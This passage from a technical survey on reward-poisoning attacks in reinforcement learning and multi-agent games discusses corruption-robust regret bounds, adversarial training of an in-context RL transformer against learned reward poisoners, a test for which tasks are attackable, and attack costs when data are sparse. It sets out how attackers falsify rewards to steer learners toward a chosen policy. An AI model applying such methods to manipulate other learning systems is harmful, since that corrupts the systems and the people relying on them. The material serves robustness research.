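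Ignoring logarithms and powers of the horizon, the main term of the regret bound is (C + 1)√(SAT), where C is the number of corrupted episodes, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps. With SA = 100 and a million steps, this term reaches a million at about 100 corrupted episodes, so the bound guarantees nothing. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaces the multiplication by C with an added term. Lykouris and colleagues note that this method is computationally inefficient.

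Neither bound helps much against the online attacks described earlier, even if only one agent is learning. Ma and colleagues' designer alters the game in every round, so Lykouris and colleagues would count every episode as corrupted, even though few of the changes reach the players. Lykouris and colleagues also assume that the adversary acts before the learner makes its random choices, whereas Liu and Lai's attacker acts after seeing whether an agent deviates.

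When a second player is also learning, its changing strategy alters an agent's rewards and transitions even without an attacker, so the agent might have to treat nearly every episode as corrupted. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* deals with this for repeated one-shot games by having all players use the same kind of algorithm. Each player predicts that its next payoffs will be like its last ones, and adjusts its strategy more cautiously when those predictions are wrong. The corruption Cᵢ is the total distance between the strategies that player i's algorithm recommends and those the player uses.

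In a two-player zero-sum game with m actions each, the bound on Row's regret is

√((2 log m + C_Row + C_Column) · log m) + C_Row,

up to constants. With ten actions each and constants of 1, this is about 3 if both players follow their algorithms, 16 if Column deviates by 100 and 116 if Row does. After 100,000 rounds in which one player has deviated by 100, the Nash gap of their average play is then about 0.001. With more players or mixed interests, a similar result guarantees an approximate correlated equilibrium, but not a particular one.

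The guarantees help less against false payoffs, because the players see the expected payoff of every action after each round. In Ma and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the designer changes the payoff for confessing against a silent partner by 1.5, and these players would see that false payoff in nearly every round. The total corruption would therefore grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and a guarantee that depends on limited corruption would not apply.

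### Training against attackers

In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) take an empirical approach rather than relying on proofs. Their learner is a transformer that adapts to a new task without changing its parameters. It bases its choices on a record of its past actions and rewards, so an attacker can mislead it by falsifying that record.

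Sasnauskas and colleagues first train the model on many tasks to predict the optimal action from such a record. They then add an attacker for each task, which learns to reduce the model's true rewards and is penalised for exceeding its budget. Meanwhile, the model learns to predict the optimal action from the corrupted record. Against a learned attacker in bandit problems, the trained model significantly outperformed standard algorithms, including some designed for corrupted rewards. They also report good results against attackers that adapt to the model and in tasks with several states.

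These attackers try to do damage rather than install a chosen policy, and the rewards they can alter are chosen at random. The method also needs someone to supply the correct action during training. With several learners, the correct action depends on what the others do, and the coordination game has two correct answers, so the trainer would have to choose an equilibrium in advance.

### Tasks that resist poisoning

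Some tasks are hard to poison even if the learner takes no precautions. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* gives a test for identifying them when a single agent learns online in a decision process that is linear in known features. It calls a task attackable if an attacker can make any no-regret learner follow the target policy in almost all episodes, using a total change to the rewards that grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

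The attacker solves a convex optimisation problem to find false rewards that leave the target's own rewards unchanged. In every state that the target visits, these rewards must make the target better than every alternative by the largest possible margin. The paper concludes that the task is attackable if and only if this margin is positive. As in game redesign, the attacker changes no rewards while the learner follows the target.

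Linear features can make this impossible because they make the reward estimates for different actions depend on each other. Suppose an agent chooses a dose of 0, 1 or 2 and models the reward as a straight-line function of the dose. The estimated reward for a dose of 1 is then always halfway between the estimates for the other two. An attacker can make all three doses look equally good, but can't make the middle one look best. If the agent kept a separate estimate for each dose, the attack would be easy, provided that rewards lower than the middle dose's true reward were possible.

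The experiments used learned linear models of three simulated control tasks, including a two-legged running robot. The attack succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases where the test classified the model as attackable, and failed in 88% to 93% of cases where the test classified it as resistant. Different training runs on the same task produced different features and therefore different classifications. Resistance here is a property of the learned model, and the paper warns that it may not carry over to the original task.

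Liu and Lai's two-step counterexample is a similar case in a game. If the target's rewards stay unchanged, the largest margin is −0.44, so an attacker who can change only rewards has to keep changing them.

A similar test for a Markov game could require a margin for every player, whatever the others do. If the margin were positive, the target would be dominant and the attack would need little poisoning. A negative margin would prove less than it does for one agent, since an attacker may be able to make a target the only equilibrium without making it dominant. An exact test for games with mixed interests would have to cover those cases too, and the set of games in which the target is the only equilibrium isn't convex.

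### Why sparse data are a poor defence

Offline attacks can fail for lack of data, which might suggest giving learners less of it. But the uncertainty that prevents the attack also prevents honest learning. The table shows this for rock-paper-scissors, assuming N records of every joint action, a radius of 1/√N and an attacker who wants both players to choose Rock with a margin of 0.01:

| Records per joint action | Radius | Largest Nash gap from honest errors | Cost of an attack that is certain to work |
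|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | impossible |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 242 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 20,600 |

The third column applies Areyan Viqueria and colleagues' bound to players who average the rewards, assuming every average is within the radius of its true value. With four records per joint action, the attacker can't be certain of success, but the players may miss the equilibrium by half of the largest possible gap even without an attack. More data reduce these errors.

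Deleting records selectively is a little more promising. In a zero-sum game, the dominant-strategy attack needs full coverage but honest learning doesn't, so removing a joint action in which both players deviate from the equilibrium would take away the attacker's guarantee without preventing honest learning. But the defender would already have to know the equilibrium to choose that joint action safely. The attacker could also switch to making the target a Nash equilibrium, which doesn't require the missing records unless they involve one of the target actions.

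Four records per joint action protect learners only if they account for their uncertainty. If the players simply average the rewards, the attacker can still steer both to Rock, at an attack cost of 8.08.
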